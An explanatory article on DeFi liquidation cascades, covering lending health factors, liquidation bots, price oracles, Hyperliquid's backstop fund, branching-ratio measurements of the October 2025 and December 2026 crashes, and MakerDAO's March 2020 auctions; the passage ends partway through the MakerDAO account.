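# What automated liquidation cascades reveal about failures among fast autonomous agents

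## What is an automated liquidation, and which programs take part?

In an automated liquidation, software closes a loan or a leveraged position without asking its owner, because the collateral no longer safely covers it. Such liquidations are routine in decentralised finance (DeFi), where programs on a public blockchain provide lending, trading and similar services. *Automated Risk Management Mechanisms in DeFi Lending Protocols* (Iftikhar, Wei and Cartlidge, 2025) reports that the money deposited in DeFi peaked at $179 billion in December 2024. Lending, the largest category, held nearly $75 billion at the end of that month.

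Most liquidations affect only one borrower. Sometimes they form a cascade, in which the sale of one borrower's collateral lowers the price enough to make other loans eligible for liquidation, and their collateral goes on sale too. The participants are mostly programs, which respond to one another within seconds. Developers are now deploying AI agents under conditions that look similar, so the record of DeFi liquidations is useful outside finance.

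### Lending without a credit check

A blockchain is a shared database that many computers keep in sync, adding records in batches called blocks and never deleting any. Ethereum, the main blockchain for DeFi, also stores programs called smart contracts. A smart contract can hold money, and it runs as written, without anyone approving the run, whenever someone sends it a transaction and pays the fee. It cannot start itself, so a liquidation happens only when someone sends a transaction to trigger it.

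A DeFi lender such as Aave or Compound consists of smart contracts. Depositors pay into a pool, borrowers draw on it, and a formula sets the interest rate. Borrowers appear only as account addresses, so the lender has no credit history to check. Bartoletti and Lipparini (2025) note in *A Theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* that the lender also cannot enforce repayment outside the blockchain. Collateral is therefore its only protection, so every loan is overcollateralised, meaning that the borrower deposits crypto-assets worth more than the loan.

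Some people borrow less than they already have because they want stablecoins (tokens that track the dollar) without selling an asset they expect to rise. Others want leverage, so they spend the loan on more of the same asset, deposit that as well, and borrow again. Chiu and Danisman (2026), in *DeFi Lending*, a Bank of Canada staff paper on the third version of Aave, traced about 20% of the volume borrowed between January 2023 and May 2025 to such loops, which only about 2% of active users ran.

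The lender measures the safety of a loan by its health factor:

health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

The liquidation threshold is the fraction of the collateral's value that counts as backing for the debt. Aave's token holders set it for each asset by vote, and it is generally lower for assets with volatile prices or thin markets. If a borrower has deposited several assets, the contract multiplies the value of each by its threshold and adds the results. Once the health factor drops below 1, the loan can be liquidated.

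### A worked example

Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ETH (ether, Ethereum's own currency) at $2,000 each and borrows $14,000 in stablecoins, and the threshold for ETH is 0.80. The health factor is $20,000 × 0.80 ÷ $14,000, or 1.14. Ignoring interest, the debt stays at $14,000, so only the price of ETH can change the health factor, which reaches 1 when ETH falls to $1,750.

Just below that price, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount in return. Aave's third version limits the repayment at this stage to half the debt. A liquidator who repays $7,000 receives 4.2 ETH, worth $7,350. The extra 5% is the liquidation bonus.

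| | ETH held | Price of ETH | Collateral value | Debt | Health factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan opened | 10 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | 1.14 |
| Price has fallen | 10 | $1,750 | $17,500 | $14,000 | 1.00 |
| After liquidation | 5.8 | $1,750 | $10,150 | $7,000 | 1.16 |

The loan is healthy again, and the price would have to fall to about $1,509 before the loan could be liquidated again. The liquidator has gained $350 before fees, and the borrower has lost the same amount. Bartoletti and Lipparini prove that the two amounts are always equal in their model.

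The 4.2 ETH matters for cascades because a liquidator who does not want to hold ETH in a falling market will sell it at once. Some liquidators have to sell part of the collateral immediately because they finance the repayment with a flash loan, which they must take out and pay back in a single transaction. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, counted 623 flash loans, worth $484 million in total, used for liquidations up to April 2021.

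Once the health factor falls below 0.95, which in the example means a price under $1,662.50, a liquidator may repay the whole debt at once. At $1,470, the 10 ETH are worth exactly the debt plus the 5% bonus. If nobody acts before the price falls below that, the collateral can't cover both, and the part of the debt left unpaid is bad debt, a loss for the lender's reserves or its depositors. The price can therefore fall 16% from the point where liquidation is first allowed before liquidation can no longer repay the lender in full.

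Repaying half the debt is more than is needed to make the loan safe again. Aave Labs, in *Overview of Aave V4's Liquidation Engine*, acknowledges that under the older rule "borrowers are often over-liquidated". In V4, a liquidator can normally repay only enough to bring the loan back to a target health factor. For example, with a target of 1.05 and the same bonus, the liquidator in the example would repay $3,333 and take ETH worth $3,500, less than half the amount that the older rule allows. The bonus also rises as the health factor falls, so liquidators earn the highest bonus on the riskiest loans. V4 launched on 30 March 2026, according to The Block's *Aave V4 launches on Ethereum mainnet with 'hub-and-spoke' architecture* (2026), and nearly all of the published evidence on Aave concerns earlier versions.

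### Why competing bots do the work

Since a smart contract cannot start itself, a lender needs outsiders to watch the loans and send the transaction that triggers a liquidation. It also needs them to supply stablecoins, because that is what the pool lent out and what its depositors want back. The discount pays them for both services. Aave's developer guide *Liquidations* invites readers to build bots to do this and warns that a high transaction fee can cancel out this bonus.

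A liquidation bot scans the loans, checks prices, estimates the profit on any loan below 1, and sends a transaction if the profit is positive. Because anyone may run one, the lender does not depend on any single operator being online. Qin and colleagues found 2,011 addresses behind 28,138 liquidations on four lending platforms over two years. Where the discount was fixed in advance, liquidators paid an above-average transaction fee in 74% of liquidations, which suggests that they were outbidding one another for a place in the next block. Ethereum adds a new block every 12 seconds, according to Unlock Blockchain's *DeFi Infrastructure*. The competition has made liquidators quick. *Liquidations* (Perez, Werner and colleagues, 2020) reported that by September 2020 they were liquidating over 70% of eligible positions on Compound immediately.

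MakerDAO, which issues the stablecoin DAI against collateral, held auctions instead during those years. Bidders first competed to repay more of the debt in exchange for all the collateral. Once a bid covered the full debt, they competed to accept less of the collateral, and the borrower kept the rest. An auction can spare the borrower a fixed discount, but it takes time and needs bidders. In Qin and colleagues' data, the average auction lasted about two hours and had two bidders.

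### Where the price comes from

A smart contract can read only what is on its own blockchain, so it needs a component called an oracle to supply outside facts such as the dollar price of ETH. Aave relies mainly on Chainlink, a network of computers that monitor prices across outside markets. Writing every small change to the blockchain would cost too much in fees, so the network publishes a new price only when the market has moved by a set percentage since the last published price. Chainlink's *What Is a Deviation Threshold?* explains this rule and uses 0.5% as its example for a volatile asset.

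Health factors therefore move in steps. In the worked example, the market price may already have fallen below $1,750 while the contract still uses a slightly higher price. When the new price arrives, every loan whose liquidation price lies between the old and new prices becomes eligible for liquidation at once, and the bots waiting for the update all respond to the same message.

### Perpetual futures and margin

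The largest liquidation events, including the record crash of October 2025, took place mainly in a different product, the perpetual future. This is a leveraged bet on a price, with no expiry date. The trader puts down margin, a deposit that absorbs losses. When losses shrink the deposit below a minimum, called the maintenance margin, the exchange forcibly closes the bet.

A small price move can be enough to trigger a liquidation. Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain, requires a maintenance margin of between 1.25% and 16.7% of the position, depending on the asset (Hyperliquid, *Liquidations*). A trader who puts down $2,500 at the maximum leverage of 40 controls a $100,000 position. A move of about 1.3% against the trader is enough to trigger a liquidation, compared with 12.5% for the ETH borrower.

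Hyperliquid's own software liquidates positions without an outside liquidator. It sends a market order, which trades at whatever price is on offer, so a failed bet on a rising price leads directly to a sale. For positions above $100,000, the software first sends an order for only 20% of the position, but any further liquidation order for the same trader in the next 30 seconds covers the entire position. If the trader's equity falls below two thirds of the maintenance margin before the market has absorbed the position, a backstop fund takes over the position directly, which keeps it off the open market. If the backstop also fails, the exchange forcibly closes other traders' winning positions, a step called auto-deleveraging, as the security firm OtterSec describes in *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*.

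Hyperliquid counts as DeFi, along with the lenders Aave, Compound and MakerDAO, because its orders and margin accounts sit on a public blockchain. Binance is a centralised exchange, where a company holds customers' money and runs the trading and liquidation software on its own servers. The two kinds of venue are connected through prices. Hyperliquid liquidates on the basis of a "mark price", the median of three figures, and for the major assets two of the three draw on prices from centralised exchanges. Hyperliquid's *Robust price indices* and *Oracle* list each exchange's weight, and Binance has the largest in both.

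### The other programs, and how fast they all act

Borrowers and traders also run their own programs to avoid liquidation by repaying debt, adding collateral or closing a bet early. Qin and colleagues consider it impractical for the average user to defend a loan by hand, because this requires constantly monitoring prices and fees. On an exchange, traders usually use a stop-loss order, which closes a position once the price reaches a chosen level and can save their remaining margin. If the trader had bet on a rise, the order also adds a sale to a falling market. On Hyperliquid, the same mark price triggers both stop-losses and liquidations.

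The buyer of what these programs sell is usually a market maker, a trading firm whose software continually posts offers to buy and sell, and adjusts or withdraws them as conditions change. The exchange engine matches those offers with incoming orders, recomputes each trader's margin and issues the forced orders. Hyperliquid's *Overview* lists a median time of 0.2 seconds between sending an order and receiving confirmation for a customer whose computer is close by, with 99% of orders confirmed within 0.9 seconds.

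Automated risk managers change the rules the other programs operate under. *Chaos Risk Agents*, a proposal on Aave's governance forum, describes the lender's "Risk Stewards" as smart contracts that make limited adjustments without a vote of the token holders, for instance to interest rates or to the cap on how much of an asset people may borrow. *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Activation*, another proposal there, adds software that runs simulations when a market nears its cap to determine whether the cap should change.

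| Program | How fast it acts | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange engine | 0.2 seconds for a typical order on Hyperliquid | The trader can add margin beforehand; on a centralised exchange, staff can suspend trading |
| Market maker | A second or less on a fast exchange | The firm can change or withdraw its offers |
| Oracle | About every 3 seconds on Hyperliquid; on Chainlink, when the price passes the set threshold | People choose the sources and thresholds in advance |
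| Liquidator | The next block, so about 12 seconds on Ethereum | The operator can stop the bot, but competitors will go on |
| Borrower's automation | The next price update or block | The owner can repay or add collateral until a liquidator acts |
| Automated risk manager | Hours or days between changes to the same setting | Token holders can change its limits; an emergency group can pause the market |

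People have nearly all their influence beforehand, when they choose thresholds, price sources and limits. According to Aave's description of its governance, an ordinary rule change needs a vote and then a waiting period of one or seven days. In an emergency, a "Guardian", an account that several people control jointly, can pause or freeze markets. Even the automated risk managers are slow compared with the trading, in which a price can go through every change in the worked example in an afternoon. In 2026, after months of incidents, *Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* proposed cutting the minimum wait between changes to six settings from 72 hours to 36.

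### Bots, AI agents and the public ledger

All of these programs are bots, meaning they follow fixed rules and act without a person approving each step. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do and acts through software tools. Given the same loan, price and fee, a simple liquidation bot will do the same thing every time, and someone who has its rules can calculate in advance the price at which it will act. An AI agent's decision depends on the model, its instructions and whatever text it has read, and a change of wording may change what it does. DeFi uses the word "agent" more loosely. The "Agents" in *Chaos Risk Agents* are bots, automated components that each hold only the permissions their task requires.

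The bots are worth studying because so much of their behaviour is on record. Qin and colleagues collected their liquidation data from a computer that stores Ethereum's complete history, including the size of each loan and the oracle's price at every past block. From MakerDAO's state on 30 April 2021, they calculated that an immediate 43% fall in the price of ETH would have made up to $1.07 billion of collateral eligible for liquidation. They could also rerun transactions against past states of the blockchain to see what a different action would have yielded. Few other settings in which autonomous programs interact allow this, and companies that deploy AI agents generally keep their logs private. According to Hyperliquid's technical overview, its public record includes every order and cancellation.

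The ledger lists addresses, and one operator may use many, so the figure of 2,011 liquidators assumes that each address belongs to a different liquidator. The ledger also doesn't show a private bot's code, or whether a bot, an AI agent or a person sent a given transaction, though an AI agent is very unlikely in data that end in 2021. Binance and the other centralised exchanges publish only what they choose to.

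A ledger shows liquidations more clearly than their causes. Chiu and Danisman found that the ten largest waves of liquidation on Aave's third version made up about 80% of the value liquidated there between January 2023 and May 2025. The largest, in August 2024, came to $258 million. But a wave is not necessarily a cascade. A sharp fall in the price of ETH that began elsewhere would expose many loans at once, even if no liquidator's sale moved the market. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of how far the price would have fallen without the forced sales, which can't be read from a ledger.

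## Did forced sales feed on one another in the record crash of October 2025?

Forced sales fed on one another only weakly on Hyperliquid, where the public record is detailed enough to measure the effect. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, estimated that each dollar of forced bitcoin selling there on 10 October 2025 set off between 10 and 20 cents of further forced selling. Most accounts of the crash describe a much stronger effect, in which liquidations drove prices down until few leveraged positions were left. Slowing liquidations down would have avoided most of the damage if they mostly caused one another, but would have helped much less if an outside shock pushed thousands of positions past their limits at once.

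### 10 October 2025 by the clock

Traders entered that Friday with heavy bets on rising prices. Amberdata, a data firm that reconstructed the crash from the records of nine large exchanges, counted $146 billion of open futures positions (the "open interest") at 13:00 UTC, nearly all of them perpetual futures. Traders betting on a rise were also paying a lot to keep their positions. Exchanges hold a perpetual future close to the market price through the funding rate, a regular payment from the more popular side of the bet to the other. According to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025), the rate had climbed from around 10% a year to nearly 30% by 6 October.

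In Amberdata's timeline, President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods at 14:57. Prices then slid for almost six hours, while liquidations ran at about $120 million an hour. In the 40 minutes after 20:50, exchanges liquidated $6.93 billion of positions. Bets on rising prices, which an exchange closes by selling, made up 90% of that. The worst minute, 21:15, accounted for $3.21 billion.

Offers to buy were disappearing at the same time. Amberdata added up the offers to buy bitcoin futures within half a percent of the market price on seven exchanges. The total was $53.6 million at the start of the afternoon, averaged $18.7 million during the 40 minutes, and fell to $170,000 at 21:27. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell, normally a tiny fraction of a hundredth of a percent, reached about 0.26% at 21:31. FTI Consulting notes that exchange interfaces froze, so some traders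 could not respond even if they were watching. Exchanges also forcibly closed some winning positions through auto-deleveraging.

After 21:30, liquidations slowed to about $370 million an hour, and prices recovered part of their losses. Bitcoin had fallen 14.9% at its lowest point but was down 6.8%, at $113,263, by 03:00 the next morning. Smaller coins swung far more. AAVE, the token of the lender Aave, fell 69% at its lowest point and ended the period down 16%. Open interest, however, was still 23% below its starting level at 03:00.

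The gap of almost six hours between the news and the worst selling is hard to explain simply. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, a companion paper about warning signs, describes the crash as a market adjusting within minutes to an unscheduled announcement of 100% tariffs, which does not fit a single announcement at 14:57. The likeliest explanation for the discrepancy is that the news came in stages, with a threat in the morning, Washington time, and the 100% figure in the late afternoon, and that Amberdata's timeline lists only the threat. If so, a new shock arrived at about the time the heavy selling began. Amberdata attributes the onset at 20:50 to a sudden drop in the value of assets that traders had posted as collateral. One of these was USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, which Binance's systems valued far below its price elsewhere.

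### What the totals count

Published totals for the crash range from under $1 billion to more than $19 billion. Most of the difference comes from how many exchanges, coins and hours each figure covers.

| Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $19 billion | FTI Consulting; Garcia Seuma | Positions closed by force across the whole market in roughly a day, belonging to about 1.6 million accounts |
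| $9.89 billion | Amberdata | Liquidations at the exchanges it tracks, 13:00 to 03:00 UTC |
| $8.30 billion | Amberdata | The part of the $9.89 billion that came from bets on rising prices, and so added sales |
| $733 million | Garcia Seuma | Forced sales that reached Hyperliquid's order book in the 15.7 hours after 20:50 |
| $644 million | Garcia Seuma | The part of the $733 million sold between 20:50 and 21:20 |

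All these figures measure the full size of the positions, which is much larger than the money traders lost. A $100,000 position backed by a $2,500 deposit counts as $100,000.

The larger totals are probably too low. The Block's *Crypto liquidations near $2 billion as bitcoin rout deepens* notes that Binance and OKX, another large exchange, report their liquidations only partially or with a delay. Missing reports would lower the totals, and late ones could place liquidations in the wrong minute.

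Hyperliquid's figures look small beside the others partly because they evidently cover only bitcoin. Garcia Seuma sorted the forced sales into price bands from $100,700 to $122,700, a range that fits no other coin. The figures also leave out positions that Hyperliquid's backstop fund took over directly, because nobody sold those on the open market. The backstop took 62.6% of the forced selling after 20:50, so the total including its share was close to $2 billion.

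### The case for a chain reaction

Amberdata describes the crash as a self-reinforcing cascade in which each forced sale used up more of the offers to buy. FTI Consulting calls it a "margin-driven liquidation spiral". The mechanism is possible because it follows from the exchanges' rules, but it remains uncertain how much of the selling it produced.

Amberdata cites the fact that 70% of the liquidations fell within 40 minutes as evidence that forced sales fed on one another. But a single large shock would also concentrate liquidations, because traders who buy at similar prices with similar leverage have liquidation prices close together.

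Open interest fell by $19.2 billion in those 40 minutes, which Amberdata treats as further proof of forced closing. But the drop was nearly three times the liquidations Amberdata recorded then. Some of the difference may be unreported liquidations, but traders also closed bets voluntarily or through stop-loss orders. Open interest measured in dollars also falls whenever prices fall, even if nobody closes a position.

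The rebound is better evidence that something other than news pushed prices down. AAVE fell 69% and recovered most of the loss within hours, which is hard to explain by changing opinions about what the token was worth. This suggests that sellers briefly had almost nobody to sell to. However, market makers can cause such a fall by withdrawing their offers, because even ordinary sales then move the price a long way. The rebound therefore doesn't show how many liquidations were caused by earlier ones.

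### How to calculate the branching ratio

The branching ratio measures that directly. It is the number of dollars of further forced selling that one dollar of forced selling sets off, on average, and it depends on two quantities:

- **Price impact, k:** the fraction by which the price falls for each dollar of forced selling.
- **Liquidation density, D:** the dollars of forced selling that a price fall triggers, divided by the size of the fall as a fraction of the price.

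Suppose bitcoin trades at $120,000, and each $1 drop in price brings another $50,000 of positions to their liquidation price. D is then $50,000 × 120,000, or $6 billion. A 1% fall, which is $1,200, would trigger $60 million of forced sales.

Now let an exchange sell V dollars of liquidated positions. The sale lowers the price by the fraction k × V. That fall triggers new forced sales worth D × k × V. Dividing by the original V gives the number of new dollars per old dollar:

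branching ratio = k × D

The new sales lower the price again and trigger a further round, which is smaller than the last by the same factor. If the ratio is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total has a limit:

total forced selling = initial forced selling ÷ (1 − branching ratio)

The table follows an initial $100 million through the first few rounds.

| | Ratio of 0.2 | Ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
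| Initial forced sales | $100 million | $100 million |
| First round they trigger | $20 million | $80 million |
| Second round | $4 million | $64 million |
| Third round | $0.8 million | $51.2 million |
| Total over all rounds | $125 million | $500 million |

Feedback increases total forced selling by a quarter at a ratio of 0.2 and multiplies it by five at 0.8. If the ratio reaches 1, the rounds stop shrinking, and the selling continues until buyers return or no positions are left to liquidate. The ratio is also the share of all forced selling that earlier forced sales caused, which is $25 million out of $125 million in one column and $400 million out of $500 million in the other.

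### The measurement on Hyperliquid

Garcia Seuma studied seven large liquidation cascades between May 2022 and October 2025, but could measure the ratio during the event itself only for the October 2025 crash. The measurement needs Hyperliquid's fill log, a public record of completed trades that identifies each forced trade and the account behind it. The log begins on 25 May 2025, after the other six cascades.

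For each period, Garcia Seuma estimated the price impact from how far the price moved at different levels of net forced selling, and calculated the liquidation density by dividing the forced sales by the total downward price movement. The table gives both in more familiar units.

| Period (UTC) | Price fall per $100 million of forced sales | Forced sales per 1% price fall | Branching ratio | Forced sales on the order book |
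|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 1.01% | $3.1 million | 0.031 | $80 million |
| 10 October, 00:00–18:00 | 0.64% | $4.1 million | 0.026 | $91 million |
| 18:00–20:50 | 0.99% | $9.8 million | 0.097 | $55 million |
| 20:50–21:20 | 0.33% | $58.7 million | 0.195 | $644 million |
| 21:20–22:10 | 2.06% | $6.8 million | 0.140 | $71 million |
| 22:10–24:00 | 23.8% | $0.1 million | 0.032 | $1 million |

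In the half hour from 20:50, the price impact was 3.33 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar and the liquidation density was $5.87 × 10⁹. Their product is 0.195, so $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by a third of a percent, which triggered another $19.5 million. By the formula above, feedback made total forced sales about 1.24 times what they would otherwise have been.

The order books were thinnest after 21:20, when most of the forced selling was over. The price impact was then six times higher than in the preceding half hour, but far fewer positions were left to liquidate for each further 1% fall, so the ratio went down. The extreme price impact late in the evening is based on just $1 million of sales and doesn't show what a $100 million sale would have done.

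Garcia Seuma checked the result in two other ways. The first was to treat the $644 million of forced sales in the opening half hour as the initial shock and all later ones as its consequence. Total forced sales were $733 million, 1.14 times the initial amount, which implies a ratio of 0.12. The second was to fit a statistical model of how the number of forced sales in one minute depends on the numbers in earlier minutes. This gives a ratio of about 0.56 even in calm markets, because forced sales tend to cluster for reasons unrelated to feedback, so only changes in the ratio are informative. It fell to 0.28 in the worst half hour, whereas a growing chain reaction should have raised it.

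These checks are weaker than they look, partly because all three estimates use the same trading log and prices. The calculation that compares $644 million with $733 million also assumes there was no feedback within the first half hour, although liquidation software can react within a second. Garcia Seuma notes that 88% of the forced sales on the order book came within 30 minutes, and takes this as a sign that an outside shock swept through the positions. The timing does count against a slow chain reaction, but a fast one could have finished in the same half hour. The estimate from price impact and liquidation density is the most useful of the three, because it doesn't depend on deciding where the initial shock ended.

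### What the backstop absorbed

The low ratio is partly due to Hyperliquid's backstop fund, which kept most of the failing positions off the order book. In the worst minute on Hyperliquid, 21:19, forced selling came to $641 million. The backstop took $576 million of it, and only $64 million reached the order book. The similar figure in the table, $644 million, covers half an hour and excludes the backstop's share.

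A rough calculation suggests how much feedback the backstop prevented. Only 37.4% of the forced selling after 20:50 reached the order book. If all of it had, and each dollar had moved the price by the same amount, the ratio would have been about 0.5 instead of 0.195, and feedback would have doubled the total. The ratio might have been even higher, since the extra sales would have used up buy orders sooner. Garcia Seuma predicts, on similar grounds, higher ratios on exchanges without such a fund. Binance would be an obvious place to test this, but it no longer publishes the individual liquidation records that outsiders would need.

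The backstop fund took over the losing positions, and it could wait for better prices only as long as it had enough money to cover further losses. The October result shows that such a fund can keep a very large amount of selling out of the market for a few critical minutes.

### Other exchanges and smaller coins

At the measured price impact, Hyperliquid's $644 million of forced sales would lower bitcoin's price by 2.1%. The downward price movements in that half hour added up to about 11%, so these sales explain about a fifth of the downward movement, which is the same 0.195 expressed in terms of price. Voluntary selling, fewer offers to buy and forced sales on other exchanges must account for the rest.

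The study's most important limitation is that it cannot separate those other causes. Suppose Binance liquidates a large position and the price there drops. Traders who profit from price differences between exchanges will soon bring Hyperliquid's price down too, and its mark price, which draws on Binance's prices, will also fall. Hyperliquid's software then sells more bitcoin, which may push the price on Binance down further. Garcia Seuma's ratio leaves out this loop and treats the fall from Binance as an outside shock. The paper acknowledges that feedback could be strong across the whole market even if it is weak within one exchange.

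A chain reaction was also least likely in bitcoin, because it has the most buyers. A sale that moves bitcoin by 0.3% could move a small coin by several percent. The published measurement does not cover the coins that fell 60% or 70%, which may have had much higher ratios.

Finally, the estimates are averages over periods of half an hour or more, so they could miss a few seconds when the ratio went above 1. They also come from a single crash. They are good evidence that most bitcoin liquidations on Hyperliquid were not caused by earlier liquidations on the same exchange, but a strong chain reaction across the market as a whole remains possible.

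### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

A market that drifts slowly towards a tipping point might give some warning. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect known as critical slowing down. Its two statistical signs are wider fluctuations and rising autocorrelation, meaning that each value resembles the one before it more closely.

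Garcia Seuma looked for both signs before the same seven crashes, using bitcoin futures data from Binance. The data covered the price, the open interest, two measures of traders' positions, and the balance between buy and sell orders that trade immediately at the best available price. Because the results can depend on technical choices, such as how many hours of data to average, Garcia Seuma ran each test in 39 versions and counted how many showed a significant rise in the days before the crash.

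| Crash | Trigger | Price | Open interest | Balance of buying and selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Collapse of the stablecoin UST and its sister token LUNA | 67% | 38% | No data |
| November 2022 | Insolvency of the exchange FTX | 67% | 54% | 26% |
| August 2024 | Unwinding of loans in Japanese yen | 72% | 8% | 3% |
| December 2024 | Closing of leveraged positions | 79% | 26% | 13% |
| February 2025 | Tariff announcement | 3% | 10% | 26% |
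| April 2025 | Tariff announcement | 85% | 21% | 0% |
| October 2025 | Tariff announcement and fall in collateral values | 10% | 59% | 74% |

*Share of the 39 versions of each test that found a significant rise in autocorrelation before the crash.*

No column gives a reliable warning. The price looks promising in five crashes but fails in the other two, including the largest on record. The balance of buying and selling stood out in October 2025 but gave almost no signal in August 2024 or April 2025, so studying October 2025 alone would have made it seem a better warning than it is. Wider fluctuations appeared before nearly every crash in most of the data, but they are no more useful because they are also common in ordinary periods.

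The two crashes without a price signal both followed sudden news. Garcia Seuma suggests that critical slowing down has no time to develop when a shock arrives within minutes, whereas an insolvency or funding problem takes hours or days to spread through a market. Seven crashes are too few to test this idea, and the April 2025 crash fits it badly because it also followed tariff news but had the strongest price signal of the seven.

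In all six crashes with the necessary data, the balance between aggressive buying and selling fluctuated less in the days beforehand. Garcia Seuma ran the same test on 300 ordinary moments to see whether this happens by chance. As a group, the six crashes differed clearly from the ordinary moments, but two of them did not stand out individually. An alarm based on this pattern would miss some crashes and go off on many days when no crash followed.

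The branching ratio doesn't work as an alarm either. Garcia Seuma estimated it for the period before each crash, using open interest as a rough substitute for liquidation density where the fill log was unavailable, and compared the results with price falls of similar depth that did not turn into cascades. Only four of the seven crashes had a ratio above the middle of the comparison group. Higher ratios beforehand were not associated with worse outcomes, and a simulation showed that the test would have detected the predicted relationship at least 96% of the time. A detailed map of the prices at which open positions would be liquidated may work better, but neither paper tests one.

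Coins did move more closely together in six of the seven crashes. The average correlation between their prices jumped at the onset to between about 0.85 and 0.90, so by then holding several coins gave a trader little protection. Because the jump did not come before the crash, it was no use as a warning.

### The sell-off of December 2026

Fourteen months after the record crash, bitcoin fell sharply again. On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. *Was Bitcoin's Crash Driven More by Leverage Than Direct Selling?* (Daodu, 2026) explains that the government did not name the algorithms, so holders couldn't tell whether bitcoin's cryptography was affected.

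Bitcoin fell in two main waves on 3 December. It first dropped almost 14% to below $53,000 before regaining part of the loss, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). It fell again later in the day. EconoTimes' *Leveraged Crypto Liquidations Reach $2.64 Billion in 24 Hours* (2026) counted 309,494 liquidated traders by that evening, and bets on rising prices made up about 84% of the amount liquidated.

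The faster wave began at about 22:30 UTC on 4 December, when bitcoin lost about 10% in 30 minutes (Berkowitz, 2026, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*). *Markets* (Amyot, 2026) reports a fall from near $47,500 to below $42,000 in the same half hour, which is closer to 12%. Bitcoin reached a low of about $40,811 on 5 December and was back at around $47,400 by 7 December.

More than 500,000 traders were liquidated. EconoTimes' *Crypto Liquidations Hit $3.62 Billion as Market Cap Drops 15.6%* (2026) covers the 24 hours to 23:25 UTC on 4 December, and EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026) covers the 24 hours to 05:30 the next morning. The two periods overlap by about 18 hours, so adding the totals would count many liquidations twice.

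Bitcoin fell 14.1% over the 24 hours to the morning of 5 December, nearly as much as the 14.9% fall at the worst point of the October 2025 crash, but the liquidations were only about a fifth as large. This may be partly because bitcoin cost less than half as much by then, so a position of the same number of coins was smaller in dollars. Traders may also have been using less leverage.

Weak and strong feedback can produce the same total of forced selling, so the total doesn't show that feedback was weaker in December. By the formula for total forced selling, $3.74 billion could come from an initial $3 billion with a branching ratio of 0.2, or from an initial $750 million with a ratio of 0.8. In the second case, earlier liquidations caused most of the forced selling.

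Data on who was selling are also inconclusive. Daodu reports figures from DWF Labs, a trading firm, that count only orders that traded immediately at the best available price. On four exchanges, sales of bitcoin perpetual futures exceeded purchases by $10.2 billion, compared with $113 million for bitcoin itself. In a separate tally, the gap was $8.3 billion for futures and $349 million for bitcoin. Amyot treats the second set of figures as a sign that the unwinding of leverage drove the fall. But as Daodu points out, the futures figures mix forced sales with sales by people who own bitcoin and want protection against a further drop. They would also include new bets on a fall.

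The experts interviewed in ABC News' *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026) mainly blamed the warnings about encryption. Deutsche Bank also blamed expected rises in US interest rates. Either could have started the selling, but neither explains how much the liquidations added to it. Finding that out would require repeating the October calculation with trade-by-trade records from December.

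## What happens when many programs share the same collateral or the same weak point?

Programs that rely on the same asset, network or software can all stop working at once, however many there are. Such correlated exposure can also cause many liquidations in a market even when forced sales do little to trigger one another, as seems to have happened with bitcoin on Hyperliquid in October 2025.

The literature review *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (Aufiero, Bartolucci and colleagues, 2025) describes a common shock as a single event that hits many institutions holding similar assets. Economists distinguish this from contagion, in which one institution's failure harms others. A lending market is in most danger when the shock hits the liquidators as well as the borrowers, because nobody is then left to clear the failing loans. This happened to MakerDAO, the issuer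 of the stablecoin DAI, in March 2020.

### MakerDAO on 12 March 2020

Ether fell 43% within hours that Thursday as the coronavirus alarmed investors, according to *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday*, an analysis by Blocknative, which monitors transactions waiting to enter Ethereum's blocks. MakerDAO required borrowers to put up ether worth at least 150% of the DAI they borrowed. Loans that fell below that level went to auction, with a 13% penalty added to the debt.

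MakerDAO waited an hour before using each new price, so that borrowers had time to repay or add collateral. Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, calculated that borrowers saved 54% of the debt at risk of liquidation on 12 and 13 March, only slightly less than the 59% they saved in the preceding months. That still left 18.1 million DAI for the liquidators.

By then the network was congested. Ethereum transaction fees are quoted in gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of computation. Blocknative puts the rate early that morning at about 30 gwei. The notes of an emergency call that day, MakerDAO's *Episode 77* (2020), mention more than 100, enough to delay the lender's own price updates. When the updates got through, loans became eligible for liquidation in large batches. The bots that start auctions performed fairly well. Kjaeer found a median delay of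 2.6 minutes between a loan becoming eligible and its liquidation, up from 0.2 minutes on other days.

The problem arose during bidding. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), the official post-mortem, reports that about 1,200 loans led to 4,447 auctions because the software split large amounts of collateral into lots. MakerDAO's *Governance Polls* (2021) mentions lots of 50 ETH, worth around $6,000 that afternoon. Small lots were meant to attract more bidders, but they also increased the number of transactions bidders had to send over a congested network.

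An auction closed if ten minutes passed without a higher bid. Some bots offered almost nothing, often the smallest fraction of a DAI that the software accepted, and paid a high fee to get the offer recorded quickly. If no other bid arrived in time, they won the ether.

Blocknative reconstructed one such auction. A bot made a near-zero bid at 15:59:50 UTC, with a fee of 200 gwei. A competing bot sent a far better bid at 16:08:01, with a fee of 450 gwei. But Ethereum processes each account's transactions in numbered order, and the network had dropped an earlier, lower-fee transaction from the competing bot, so its new bid could not go through until the missing transaction did. The bot tried again at 16:15:31 with a fee of 4,500 gwei. The higher fee did not help because the bot had no way to clear its own queue, and the ten-minute auction had already ended.

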